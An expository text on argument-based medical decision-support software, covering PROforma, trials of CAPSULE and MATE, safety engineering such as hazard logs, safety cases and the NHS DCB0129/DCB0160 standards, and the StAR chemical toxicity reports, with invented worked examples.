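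The Logic of Argument differs from ordinary logic in two ways. First, every new argument counts, because it gives a further reason to believe or doubt the claim, whereas in ordinary logic a second proof adds nothing. Second, a program can hold reasons both for and against the same claim, because each reason stays attached to its grounds. Medical knowledge is full of such conflicts, and ordinary logic breaks down if it can prove both a statement and its opposite.

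The program can also build arguments about other arguments. A reason to doubt an assumption behind an argument weakens that argument. For example, "This kidney test is fourteen months old" weakens a reason for thinking metformin safe for one particular man, although it has no direct bearing on whether metformin is a good drug.

General knowledge also makes a program less brittle. If a program has been given the relevant general knowledge of how diseases cause symptoms, it can construct an argument about a case that nobody foresaw, such as the *Coccidioides* infections that MYCIN could not handle.

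The domino model extends this scheme from making decisions to carrying them out. Its diagram has six boxes, for beliefs about the situation, goals, candidate solutions, commitments, plans and actions. The arrows between them stand for kinds of reasoning. Those on the left lead from beliefs through goals and candidates to a commitment, and those on the right lead from the commitment to a plan and then to actions. Actions produce new information, which changes the beliefs. Fred's endoscopy was an action, and its negative result became a belief that reopened the decision.

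PROforma turns the arrows of the domino model into four types of task that a clinician can assemble on a screen:

- A decision contains the options, the patterns for building arguments about them, and the rules for recommending one or more options in the light of the arguments.
- A plan groups other tasks, in sequence or side by side, and can include conditions for stopping early.
- An action affects the outside world, for example by sending an alert.
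- An enquiry obtains information from a person or another computer system.

Every task also has a goal and can have conditions that must hold before it starts. Fred's care would be a plan containing an enquiry about his appetite, an action to order the endoscopy and a decision about the cause. Fox describes each task type becoming a type of web page. An enquiry becomes a form, and a decision becomes a list of options. The user can open any option to see its arguments, then open any argument to see its logic and the evidence behind it.

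### A treatment decision worked through

As an example of such a page, suppose a PROforma program compares metformin with linagliptin for the 71-year-old man with diabetes whose old kidney test misled the software. Linagliptin is a newer diabetes drug that leaves the body mostly through the gut. The knowledge base in this example is invented and much smaller than a real one.

| Option | Argument | Fact about the patient | Evidence behind the argument |
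|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | For: it lowers blood sugar | Blood sugar above target | Clinical trials |
| Metformin | For: it is the usual first drug | Has taken no diabetes drug yet | Treatment guideline |
| Metformin | For: his kidneys can clear it | Filtration rate of 62, fourteen months ago | Safety limits in the drug's licence |
| Metformin | For: it is cheap | None needed | Price list |
| Metformin | Against: it often upsets the stomach | None needed | Clinical trials |
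| Linagliptin | For: it lowers blood sugar | Blood sugar above target | Clinical trials |
| Linagliptin | For: it is safe even with weak kidneys | None needed | The drug's licence |
| Linagliptin | Against: it is not the usual first drug | Has taken no diabetes drug yet | Treatment guideline |
| Linagliptin | Against: it costs more | None needed | Price list |

The simplest way to combine the arguments, described by Fox and Krause, is to calculate the percentage of each option's arguments that support it. Four of the five arguments about metformin support it (80%), compared with two of the four about linagliptin (50%), so the program recommends metformin.

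Now suppose the doctor replaces the old filtration rate with the hospital's newer figure of 26. The argument about the kidneys now counts against metformin, and nothing else in the table changes. The display works very well, because she can see exactly which reason has changed and why. But counting arguments fails as a way of choosing a drug, because it gives cost the same weight as safety. Metformin still has three supporting arguments out of five, or 60%, so it stays ahead of linagliptin, although it could now make the man's blood dangerously acidic.

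PROforma lets a program's author deal with this in the rules for recommending an option. One rule could reject any drug the patient cannot safely take, whatever its score. Fox's group also worked on general rules about hazards. But the author then has to decide, when writing the program, which harms are serious enough to override the count. A doctor reviewing the advice needs to see the rejection rule as well as the arguments.

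The count also depends on how the author phrases the arguments. In the table, price and the guideline each appear twice, once in favour of metformin and once against linagliptin. If the author had recorded the same facts only in metformin's favour, linagliptin would have no arguments against it. It would then score 100%, higher than metformin's 80%, even for a patient with healthy kidneys. MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar weakness.

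### What the trials measured

The researchers who built these programs tested several of them with doctors. The trial of CAPSULE, which advised general practitioners on prescribing, was the most informative about displayed reasons. Walton, Gierl and colleagues, including Fox, reported it in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (1997). Forty-two general practitioners in Oxfordshire each prescribed for 36 cases on a laptop in their own consulting rooms. The team had written the cases from the notes of patients who came to a health centre on a single morning, and five experts had agreed on the best treatments for each.

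For twelve cases, a doctor saw only an alphabetical list of drugs. For another twelve, the program gave a short list of recommended drugs with the best at the top. For the remaining twelve, it gave the same kind of list, and the doctor could press a key to see the reasons for each recommendation. For example, it showed that one drug was generic and recommended by the national formulary, but relatively expensive.

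| | Alphabetical list | Recommendations | Recommendations with reasons available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the doctor overlooked a cheaper, equally effective drug (median) | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Agreement with the experts, out of 8 (median) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The recommendations clearly helped, but the reasons made no measurable difference, and 17 of the 42 doctors never looked at them. Of the 41 doctors interviewed afterwards, 36 found the system easy to use, but only five found the explanations helpful.

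This result is disappointing for anyone who thinks doctors need to see the argument, though there are several grounds for caution. The explanations were short and told doctors little they would not already know about common drugs. The reasons had also seemed to help in the pilot study, where doctors overlooked a cheaper drug in 20% of cases with recommendations alone and in 12% when they could also see the reasons.

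The main trial had a flaw that affects the comparison between recommendations with reasons and recommendations alone. Walton and colleagues meant to use each of three sets of cases equally often with each kind of support, but a mistake in the design prevented this. Doctors worked on the first set two-thirds of the time when reasons were available, but only a sixth of the time when they had recommendations alone. If the first set was harder, this could have hidden a benefit of the reasons. Walton and colleagues concluded after further analysis that the mistake had not biased the trial, but their detailed argument concerns the comparison between the recommendations and the alphabetical list.

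More importantly, the advice was never wrong by the trial's standard. The team had built the knowledge base of 800 facts to reproduce the experts' decisions exactly, and scored the doctors on how closely they agreed with those experts. A doctor who looked at the reasons and rejected the top recommendation could only lose points. The trial could show whether reasons make doctors follow good advice more often, but not whether reasons help them catch bad advice, which is the main purpose of reviewable reasoning.

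While building CAPSULE, Walton and colleagues found that they could not reproduce the experts' choices without knowing which drugs the patient preferred and how well each had worked before. General practitioners' computers recorded neither. In routine use, the program would have lacked arguments based on this information, and a doctor reading its list of reasons would have had to notice that they were missing.

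The group also used simulated cases in 2000 to test RAGs, a system that helped general practitioners interpret a family history of breast or ovarian cancer. LISA, a web-based system from 2005, supported doctors treating children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in a clinical trial. Fox writes that every trial of a PROforma system up to about 2014 found measurable benefits for clinical decisions, and that some of the improvements were dramatic. He designed the language, so he is not a neutral judge. Even if he is right, we can't tell from the benefit of a whole system how much the arguments contributed. In the Leeds study, for example, a paper form produced more than half of the improvement.

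The most ambitious of the systems was MATE, which supported the weekly meetings where surgeons, cancer specialists and others agree on treatment for breast cancer patients. These meetings are often rushed. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2011), in *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, cite a review of more than a thousand English cancer teams, 30% of which had no written protocol for managing patients. MATE displayed a summary of the patient, highlighted the treatments it recommended and the research trials the patient might join, and gave the evidence for each recommended option.

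Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2012), in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*, audited MATE at the Royal Free Hospital in London. MATE's recommendations agreed with clinical guidelines in 97% of 984 cases, compared with 93.2% for the team's own recommendations. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for research trials.

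The second result is probably more useful, because checking every patient against every trial's entry criteria is tedious work that busy people do badly. The difference in agreement with guidelines is harder to interpret, since a program whose knowledge comes largely from guidelines ought to agree with them. Some of the team's departures from guidelines may have been mistakes and others sensible responses to a patient's frailty or wishes, but measuring agreement doesn't show which were which. The audit compared the program's recommendations with the team's, so it did not measure whether reading the arguments changed anyone's mind. Patkar and colleagues called for more research on cost-effectiveness and patient outcomes.

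CAPSULE is therefore the only one of the four trials that gave doctors the same advice with and without its reasons. It found that showing the reasons had no effect, but in conditions where they had little chance to be useful. The trials are decent evidence that PROforma systems can give good advice and that doctors will accept it, but they provide almost no evidence on whether seeing the arguments improves doctors' decisions.

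### Can counting replace probabilities?

Critics of argumentation objected that a sensible choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, and that a count of arguments ignores both. Classical decision theory multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is, then adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. If good control of blood sugar is worth 1 point and dangerous acidity is worth −1,000, even a 1-in-500 chance of acidity lowers the drug's total by 2 points, which is more than its benefit. In a count of arguments, enough points about price could outweigh that risk.

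Fox and Krause could reply that nobody knows whether the figure should be 1,000. They point out that people value treatments in several ways at once. A drug may be painless, cheap and easy to take at home, while surgery is more likely to work but may leave the patient with a poorer quality of life. Any formula that combines these into a single number is open to dispute, but so is counting the arguments, because it gives every consideration the same weight. That is also a judgement, and few doctors would defend it if they saw it written down.

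Their reply on probability is stronger, because they had evidence that exact figures often make little difference. Fox's own 1980 comparison had found that crude rules did as well as calculated probabilities, and Fox and Krause cite two further studies. In one, a simple rule that weighted all evidence equally classified patients as having had a heart attack or not as well as a precise calculation did. In the other, a study of gynaecological diagnosis, a qualitative method and a probabilistic one gave different results only when the patient had a rare condition.

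These results make sense because, if most of the findings point towards the right disease, almost any reasonable way of adding them up will put that disease first. The weights matter when the evidence is mixed, and many patients do not have mixed evidence. Hasman reports that in early work on computer diagnosis, too, the choice of method mattered less than whether the data were relevant.

Some studies of abdominal pain, however, point the other way. The Leeds program became significantly less accurate when de Dombal's team replaced measured frequencies with doctors' estimates, so in that case the numbers did matter. The choice of method can also affect accuracy, even on the same data. CLRC, a machine-learning research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, applied several methods to data on 6,387 patients with abdominal pain. A simple version of Bayes' rule was right 74% of the time,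 close to the consultants' 76%, while a decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of questions, was right 64% of the time. Neither method counts arguments, so the comparison does not settle the dispute.

Rare diseases are a more serious problem for the reply, because missing them barely lowers overall accuracy. Of the 304 patients in the first Leeds trial, seven had a perforated ulcer, which is an emergency. A program that missed all seven would have lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. So two methods can both score 70% while one regularly misses the patients most at risk. The gynaecology study found its differences in the less common conditions, and its author concluded that a qualitative method would do as well if its designers made sure it could detect them. Designers can do that by adding special arguments for dangerous diseases, but they have to think of each disease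 in advance.

Counting arguments, like MYCIN's certainty factors, also goes wrong when pieces of evidence are not independent. Suppose the patient with suspected appendicitis has nausea as well as loss of appetite. Even if the two nearly always occur together, a program that counts arguments will count the nausea as a separate reason. The simple form of Bayes' rule has the same problem. If nausea has the same frequencies as loss of appetite, adding it raises the probability of appendicitis from 85% to 92%, when it should stay close to 85%. Networks of probabilities can represent the connection between the two findings. In the Logic of Argument, an author could add an argument that the second finding is redundant, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

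Much of this dispute concerns how a program should weigh arguments, which is separate from whether it should show them. Fox and Krause themselves allowed an argument's strength to be a probability where good figures exist. A program could list its reasons in words, give each one a measured weight, and use the weights to rank the options. The doctor could still dispute the old kidney test, and a serious danger would count for more than a low price. Where nobody has reliable figures, listing the arguments without weights is more honest than inventing numbers, as long as the doctor treats the number of arguments on each side as a rough guide.

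### PROforma in use

PROforma became an open standard in 2003, and companies built commercial tools on it. Fox, writing in about 2014, lists a national programme in New Zealand that helped general practitioners manage common conditions such as childhood asthma. He also mentions a symptom checker for patients that Britain's National Health Service ran, though his source is a case study by the company that supplied the technology. MATE was in routine use at the Royal Free Hospital when Patkar and colleagues published their audit.

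The later work has concentrated on cancer. Several of Fox's collaborators moved to the company Deontics, which develops systems of this type. *Breast Cancer Decision Support* compares the Deontics system with Watson for Oncology, which used machine learning, on 208 patients whose breast cancer had not spread. The standard for both was the opinion of a panel of surgeons and cancer specialists. The researchers wanted to know whether a rule-based system might have advantages in picking out patients whose treatment is standard enough that the team does not need to discuss them. They considered 165 of the 208 suitable for treatment without discussion. If a hospital used the system this way, the system's reasons would matter more than they did in MATE's meetings, because no team would check the advice for those patients.

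Argumentation has also spread beyond PROforma, to a system called StAR that reports on toxic chemicals and, more recently, to work with language models. In MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview with a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Fox regretted that companies had used his group's technology without its methods for actively managing safety. He had assumed that developers would accept a duty of care like that of drug manufacturers, but later thought this naive. In his experience, the companies concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and he expected AI to need regulation much as medicines do.

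## Safety engineering for medical expert systems

The safety methods that Fox thought companies had ignored came largely from RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions), a project he set up in the early 1990s. It dealt with expert systems for safety-critical uses, where a malfunction or a user's mistake can injure or kill people. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) describes the project's partners. The Imperial Cancer Research Fund and Queen Mary and Westfield College studied how a program could reason about safety. Lloyd's Register of Shipping was interested in assessing safety-critical software, the law firm Masons Solicitors in liability for accidents, and the company Integral Solutions in a tool for building such systems.

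The RED project treated the medical adviser itself as a source of hazards. In his interview with MIRI, Fox mentions three: developers might program the system incorrectly, its knowledge might lead it to prescribe inappropriate treatment, or doctors who relied on it might lose their own skills. He and Subrata Das, who worked on the project's logic, described their approach in *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book that combines conventional software engineering with methods for building programs that reason. Most earlier research had examined whether decision support improves doctors' decisions. Fox wrote in *Designing Safety into Medical Decisions and Clinical Processes* (2001) that interest was only beginning to turn to safety.

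### Why correct software can give unsafe advice

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. That rules out many coding errors, but the specification of a medical expert system includes medical knowledge, which may be wrong. Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994), in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, therefore distinguish intrinsic safety from consequential safety. A system is intrinsically safe if its knowledge base is intact and its programs run as intended, and consequentially safe if people can act on its advice without coming to harm. They thought the problem of consequential safety was inevitable in any field that nobody fully understands.

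Suppose a knowledge base contains two rules about a drug: "prescribe it if the kidney filtration rate is above 30" and "never prescribe it if the rate is below 45". An automatic check would find that the rules contradict each other for a patient with a rate of 40. If both rules used 30 but the safe limit was 45, the check would find nothing wrong, and only someone who knows the drug could catch the mistake.

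Missing knowledge is even harder to detect, as with the *Coccidioides* infections that MYCIN could not diagnose. Fox and Thomson (2003) note in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that advice may also fail to account for an unusual combination of illnesses or a local shortage of resources. They conclude that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base complete or objectively correct, because it can only capture current professional and scientific opinion.

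### Four approaches to safety

Fox and Thomson found four approaches to quality and safety in the literature. The metformin program, with its fourteen-month-old kidney test, shows how the approaches differ.

| Approach | What developers do | Effect on the metformin error |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous software engineering | Specify, build and test the software by strict methods | None, because the software ran correctly |
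| Quality control of medical content | Search the rules for contradictions and gaps, have experts read them, and try them on standard cases | An expert might notice that the rule accepts a test of any age |
| Hazard management during operation | Build in checks that look for danger while the system is running | The program could withhold its advice until someone repeats the test |
| Documentation for review | Record the design, the evidence and the safety decisions | A hospital could discover that the rule assumes a recent test |

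Using every method on every product would be expensive. The strictest software methods need skills that few developers have, and the cost could deter companies from building useful systems. So Fox and Thomson recommend that developers match their effort to the risk. They borrow a principle from industries such as power and aerospace, where developers must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" but need not spend without limit on ever-smaller improvements.

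To estimate the risk, developers would begin with a short hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, in which a team applies a set of guide words to each step of a design. For the step where the metformin program reads the kidney test, "no" could mean that the result is missing, "more" that a unit error has made it too high, "late" that it is out of date, and "other than" that it belongs to another patient. For each possibility, the team asks what could cause it and how it would affect the patient. The guide words help the team think of failures that have never occurred, but can't guarantee that the team thinks of every one.

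Fox and Thomson would then assign the system to one of four risk levels. Level 1 systems give advice that could itself cause avoidable harm, such as recommending a drug that is unsafe for the patient. Level 2 systems may overlook a condition that needs treatment, and level 3 systems may fail to anticipate later problems, for instance by not telling staff what a colleague has done. At level 4, the team can identify no consequences for patients' health. For levels 1 to 3, the designers must address every hazard the team finds, and testing must show that they have done so.

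They offered the levels only as a basis for discussion. The levels classify failures by kind but not by how many people they affect. The lead-screening alert in Boston would probably belong in level 2, but it failed silently for more than two years. A fault of that kind could do more damage than a level 1 error that affects a single patient.

Companies also had a legal reason to take this work seriously. Fox and Thomson took legal advice and concluded that a court would almost certainly find that suppliers owed a duty of care to patients and to the clinicians using the system. A disclaimer would offer little protection. A company's best practical evidence that it had not been negligent could be its records of following an explicit safety process.

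### Checking a chemotherapy plan

Cancer treatment was a natural test for hazard management during operation, because the dose of chemotherapy that fights a tumour is often close to one that threatens the patient's life. Many patients receive chemotherapy in clinical trials, whose protocols specify the treatment in detail. According to Hammond and colleagues, a clinic might use as many as 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. They studied many protocols, talked to clinical and pharmacy staff, and turned the precautions they found into general safety rules for a program called OaSiS. Like Stanford's ONCOCIN, which strongly influenced its design, OaSiS recommended treatment according to a protocol. Doctors could change the recommendation, and OaSiS checked their changes against the safety rules.

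A hypothetical patient is taking cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys. Chemotherapy has weakened his defences, and he develops an infection. His doctor adds the antibiotic gentamicin, which can also damage the kidneys. Under one of the general rules, the program rejects an added treatment if five conditions hold.

| Condition in the general rule | In this case |
|---|---|
| The plan requires the original treatment | The trial protocol requires cisplatin |
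| The original treatment has a certain effect | Cisplatin can damage the kidneys |
| The effect is potentially hazardous | The patient could lose kidney function |
| The added treatment makes the effect worse or more likely | Gentamicin can also damage the kidneys |
| There is an alternative to the added treatment without this effect | Another antibiotic would treat the infection |

The conditions also explain the objection. The screen could display, "Gentamicin may add to the kidney damage from cisplatin. Consider an antibiotic that is safer for the kidneys." If the doctor knows the laboratory has found bacteria that only gentamicin will kill, she can see that the last condition is false and explain why she is overruling the program.

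General rules need much less medical knowledge than a list of forbidden combinations. Twenty drugs that damage the kidneys form 190 possible pairs, but the program needs only 20 facts, one for each drug, to recognise them all. It can also flag a pair that nobody thought to list. A pharmacist can check 20 facts in an afternoon. However, the rule treats "potentially hazardous" as yes or no, so a program that applied it strictly could warn as strongly about a slight risk as about a grave one.

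Other rules cover different dangers. One makes the program avoid a treatment that weakens an essential drug if there is an alternative. For example, aspirin makes a form of interferon less effective, but the painkiller indomethacin does not. Another makes it recommend a protective measure, such as giving fluids before chemotherapy that is likely to cause vomiting. A fourth makes it warn about actions that are dangerous if done incorrectly, such as giving the drug adriamycin, which can leak out of the vein.

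The gentamicin rule has a gap in its final condition. If no other antibiotic will work, the condition fails and the rule produces no objection, even though the danger to the patient's kidneys is the same. The doctor may be right to use gentamicin, but would still want a warning and a plan for monitoring the kidneys. The designers would have to add a separate rule to provide them.

Timing is another weakness. Doctors should avoid gentamicin during cisplatin treatment and immediately afterwards, but the first version of the rules could not represent the order of events. Nor could it distinguish what is safe from what somebody has permitted. Hammond and colleagues were therefore experimenting with a richer logic, in which a program can attach labels to statements:

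- [SAFE]a means that action a is safe.
- [AUTH]a means that someone has authorised action a.
- [OBLG]f means that f is obligatory.
- [t1, t2]f means that f is true from time t1 to time t2.

With these labels, the program could record that a consultant has authorised gentamicin even though it is not safe, or that the kidneys remain vulnerable for several days after a dose of cisplatin.

Hammond and colleagues published the rules before OaSiS was first tried in a clinic, so their paper is evidence that people can write such rules, but not that the rules prevent harm. Two years later, Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt (1996) still called OaSiS a prototype in *Safety reasoning in medical decision support*. They had also found that its safety knowledge could help draft the safety clauses of new trial protocols, so that precautions are in the plan before any patient starts treatment.

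Fox and Thomson later proposed "guardian" functions that would monitor how people use a decision-support system and intervene if a decision looked inappropriate. Designers of systems built on language models, which generate text from patterns learned in large collections of writing, have adopted a similar arrangement. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (2026) specifies that software outside the language model must block any change to a patient's care until a clinician has signed it digitally. If the model fails, a rule-based program takes over. The signature requirement is simple to enforce, but it contains no medical knowledge. Unlike the rule about kidney damage, it would not show the doctor what is wrong with gentamicin.

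### Hazard logs and the NHS standards

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has turned much of this approach into two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the hospitals, general practices and other organisations that use it. The NHS introduced them in 2009, and the current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents, and appoint a clinical safety officer throughout the product's development.

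NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists three documents that suppliers use to show they comply: a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The hazard log must record each hazard's history from discovery to continued monitoring, with a date or version number for every update. An entry for the metformin program might look like this, with severity and likelihood each rated on an invented scale from 1 to 5.

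| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The program recommends metformin on the basis of an outdated kidney test |
| Possible harm | The drug builds up and makes the patient's blood dangerously acidic |
| Initial risk | Severity 4 × likelihood 3 = 12 |
| Controls | The screen shows the date of the test, and the program asks for a new one after six months |
| Remaining risk | Severity 4 × likelihood 2 = 8 |
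| Decision | Acceptable if monitoring continues |
| Monitoring | A monthly count of recommendations that rely on old tests, and reports from users |

The severity stays at 4 because the controls make the error less likely but no less harmful. The likelihoods are the team's estimates, so a reviewer would learn more by asking why the team lowered the figure from 3 to 2 than by checking the multiplication. The six-month limit also does not fix everything that went wrong. If the practice had tested the man's kidneys three months earlier and another hospital had then recorded a much worse result, the program would still have used the practice's figure.

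The manufacturer cannot fully solve this problem because it does not know which hospitals send their results to which practices. Each practice knows, or can find out, which hospitals send it results, so it makes sense to have a separate standard for organisations that use the software. Under that standard, DCB0160, the practice has to assess the product's risks in its own setting.

Medelic, a company whose software helps medical practices decide how urgently patients need care, says that its hazard log lists more than 150 hazards and that it reviews each one every quarter. The hazards include the software failing to recognise chest pain as a possible heart problem and a patient giving misleading information. This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence of what a hazard log contains than of how well the company controls the hazards.

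### The safety case

A hazard log lists individual dangers, while a safety case argues, with evidence, that the system as a whole is acceptably safe for a stated use. The system's developers write the safety case. Habli and colleagues quote the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that this is useful because writing the argument down exposes unstated assumptions, which others can then question.

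In the safety case for the metformin program, the developers might claim that the program is acceptably safe for recommending a first diabetes drug to adults in general practice. They could argue that it never recommends metformin when the latest filtration rate in the record is below 30, and give the results of 2,000 test cases as evidence. They could also argue that doctors will notice an old test because its date is on the screen, and cite a study in which doctors used the display. A reviewer can question each step. If all 2,000 test cases had complete records, the tests did not cover patients whose latest result is in another hospital. If the doctors in the study knew that researchers were watching for mistakes, they may have been more careful than usual.

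Fox and Thomson wanted users to be able to read a summary of this argument inside the application and get the full version on request. A doctor could then find out, for example, that nobody had tested the program on patients with incomplete records.

The standards are less well suited to software that learns from data. NHS England is reviewing them, partly because it says they do not adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence, and partly because developers now improve small parts of a product continually instead of building it in a single sequence of steps. Its officials held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, healthcare providers and safety officers in 2025. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory standards but found the existing means of ensuring compliance insufficient. NHS bodies currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards. Legislation that came into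 force in 2025 and 2026 allows future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on suppliers.

A public consultation on revising both standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. During the consultation, four experts argued in *BMJ Innovations* that the NHS's plans for digital care lacked suitable safety architecture and risked spreading harm "at an unprecedented scale", as Healthcare in Europe's *“From bricks to clicks”?* (2026) reported. Medical device law also covers some of these products.

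### Why testing alone is not enough

A company might ask why it should write a long argument when it could simply test the product on many patients. The difficulty is the number of cases it would need. If a program makes a dangerous error in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent test cases without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 cases, on average, has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test cases without one. So a program that passes all 3,000 probably has a lower error rate. But if doctors use it 200,000 times a year, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows almost 200 dangerous errors a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, its developers would need about 300,000 cases without a dangerous error, and experts would have to establish the right answer for each.

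The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble future patients and that nobody changes the program afterwards. Neither assumption is safe in medicine. Treatments change, and the Leeds program showed that accuracy can fall when a system moves to another hospital.

For systems that pose significant risks, many safety engineers do not accept testing alone as sufficient evidence of safety. They want developers to understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or reduces each one. Tests then check that understanding. For example, a developer who can show that every metformin recommendation passes through a single check of the kidney-function limit does not need 300,000 test cases to argue that the program will respect it.

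This standard is hard for components that learn from data to meet, because nobody understands a large learned model so thoroughly. Engineers who accept the argument try to rely on the model as little as possible. They surround it with simpler software that they understand, which blocks dangerous outputs, and base the safety case mainly on that software. Such a guard works well for a chemotherapy dose, which a short program can compare with a fixed maximum, but badly for a diagnosis, because a guard able to recognise every wrong answer would have to be as good at diagnosis as the model.

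Habli and colleagues examined the AI Clinician, an experimental sepsis program. Every four hours, it uses 48 items from the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The record does not include all the fluid that a patient loses or retains, so the program could recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. Setting a maximum dose would prevent an extreme recommendation, but not an ordinary dose that is wrong for that patient.

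One can reasonably object to requiring near-complete understanding, since doctors prescribe some poorly understood drugs because trials have shown that they help, and nobody fully understands how an experienced doctor reaches a diagnosis. Testing a few thousand representative cases might be enough where an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. The argument against relying on tests is strongest for rare, severe errors, especially in software that changes often, because a good average result is weak evidence that such errors won't occur.

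Habli and colleagues agree that a safety case written once, before release, is not enough for a learned system. They want developers to keep collecting evidence and revising the case, because the system changes how clinicians work and this can invalidate the original assumptions. Fox told MIRI that existing techniques would help with specialist systems in situations their designers can anticipate, but he saw no convincing reason to believe that these techniques could guarantee the safety of a far more general medical intelligence.

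### Reviewing the system and reviewing its advice

A safety case covers the whole system, and experts can examine it for weeks before anyone uses the product. The metformin program could have an excellent safety case and still give this man bad advice, because "acceptably safe" allows for some errors and his may be one of them. A doctor reviewing one recommendation has perhaps a minute, but she can ask the patient about things the developers could not have known, such as this man's stay in hospital.

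When a system fails to give advice, as with the missing lead-screening alerts, the clinician has nothing to review, so someone has to examine the system's records instead. Fox and Thomson recommend two audit trails. A clinical trail records the patient's data and the decisions, and an operations trail keeps a timestamped record of what the software did and what it exchanged with other systems.

The two kinds of review also depend on each other. Developers often rely on the doctor's judgement as a control in the hazard log, expecting her to reject bad recommendations. Habli and colleagues point out that the software's safety then can't be established in isolation, because the clinician has become part of the system. If she tends to accept whatever appears on the screen, the remaining risk is higher than recorded in the log. Developers who list her as a control should therefore test whether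 doctors using their display catch wrong advice.

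## StAR and DEREK: argued reports on chemical hazards

Fox's group also applied argumentation to toxic chemicals, in a project called StAR (Standardised Argument Report). The project aimed to build a program that could advise on whether a new chemical might cause cancer. The partners included psychologists at City University in London and LHASA UK, a not-for-profit organisation in Leeds that already had a program for predicting toxicity. In *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?*, Krause, Fox and Judson (1995) described a prototype and explained why they wanted it to give its verdict in words.

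### Few tests and many curves

Krause and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known chemicals to see whether they cause cancer, and had definitely linked 30 to cancer in humans. Since researchers cannot deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen, most of the evidence comes from animals. Researchers give the animals much larger doses than people would encounter so that any effect appears within a reasonable time, and then have to estimate the risk at low doses.

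An invented example shows how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose a daily dose of 100 milligrams causes tumours in half of a group of rats. If the risk is proportional to the dose, then the risk at 0.01 milligrams, a ten-thousandth as much, is 1 in 20,000. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, the risk is 1 in 200 million. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, the risk may be zero. Testing 50 more rats at half the original dose might not show which model is right. The first model predicts tumours in 12 or 13 rats and the second in 6, so a result of 9 would be compatible with either.

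Krause and colleagues reproduce a chart in which curves fitted to the same real data give low-dose predictions that differ by many orders of magnitude. A British government committee on carcinogens had complained of the same "disturbingly wide variation in risk estimates depending on the model adopted" and declined to support routine use of such calculations.

Researchers also have to extrapolate from animals to people. Parsons and McBurney give the example of formaldehyde, which caused nasal cancers in rats but not in mice. Studies of people who worked with it found no significant increase in nasal cancers, but did find more brain cancers and leukaemias, for which nobody had a plausible biological explanation.

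Krause and colleagues accepted numerical estimates where good data exist, as for the failure rates of electronic parts. A company with a hundred untested chemicals lacks such data but still has to decide which to investigate first. Krause and colleagues designed StAR to help with that choice, not to decide whether a chemical should go on sale.

### From a molecule to a verdict

StAR borrowed its first step from LHASA's program DEREK ("deductive estimation of risk from existing knowledge"). Schering Agrochemicals had developed an early version and donated it to LHASA. DEREK contains a library of structural alerts, molecular fragments that toxicologists associate with a particular kind of harm. The user draws a molecule, and the program highlights any fragment that matches an alert and describes the suspected harm.

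A match by itself is weak evidence, because the body may not absorb the chemical or may not convert it into its harmful form. After finding an alert, StAR therefore searched its knowledge base for arguments for and against the hazard in the circumstances the user had described, such as the species exposed. It then reported a verdict with the grounds for each argument, and the user could click on an argument for more detail.

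In the main example, the user draws aniline and specifies that guinea pigs will be exposed to it. Toxicologists normally regard aniline as a carcinogen. The program recognises it as an aromatic amine, a type of chemical that can cause cancer after the body has converted it into a more reactive form. It finds one argument on each side:

- For: the chemical's logP, a measure of how much more readily it dissolves in fat than in water, suggests that fatty tissue will absorb it easily.
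- Against: the animal's body is unlikely to convert it into a form that causes cancer directly.

The verdict is "equivocal" because there is an argument on each side. If the user had entered a logP below 2.0, the supporting argument would have disappeared and the verdict would have been "improbable". Published logP values for aniline are close to 0.9. Krause and colleagues had simplified the database and warned that some of their examples might be chemically naive, so the discrepancy doesn't count against the method. The grounds matter because a chemist who reads the argument about logP can check the figure and correct the verdict, much as the doctor could question the fourteen-month-old kidney test.

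StAR also kept showing an argument when another outweighed it, whereas many formal reasoning systems discard a defeated conclusion. Krause and colleagues wanted the user to see every suspected hazard, together with any reasons for discounting it, and to make the final judgement.

The report on aniline also gave a belief of 0.68 and a plausibility of 0.76. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Krause and colleagues had chosen the underlying figures more or less arbitrarily, as an illustration. They were also unsure what such numbers should mean. A figure of 0.68 could be an exposed person's lifetime chance of developing cancer, which they thought nobody could realistically calculate from structural alerts. Or it could be how strongly an expert believes the chemical is a carcinogen, which they thought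 might be possible to estimate in some cases.

### Why "probable" was not a number

Krause and colleagues also discuss six terms that Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox defined in 1993. Each term describes which arguments a program can construct about a claim. An argument is consistent if the facts and rules it uses do not contradict one another.

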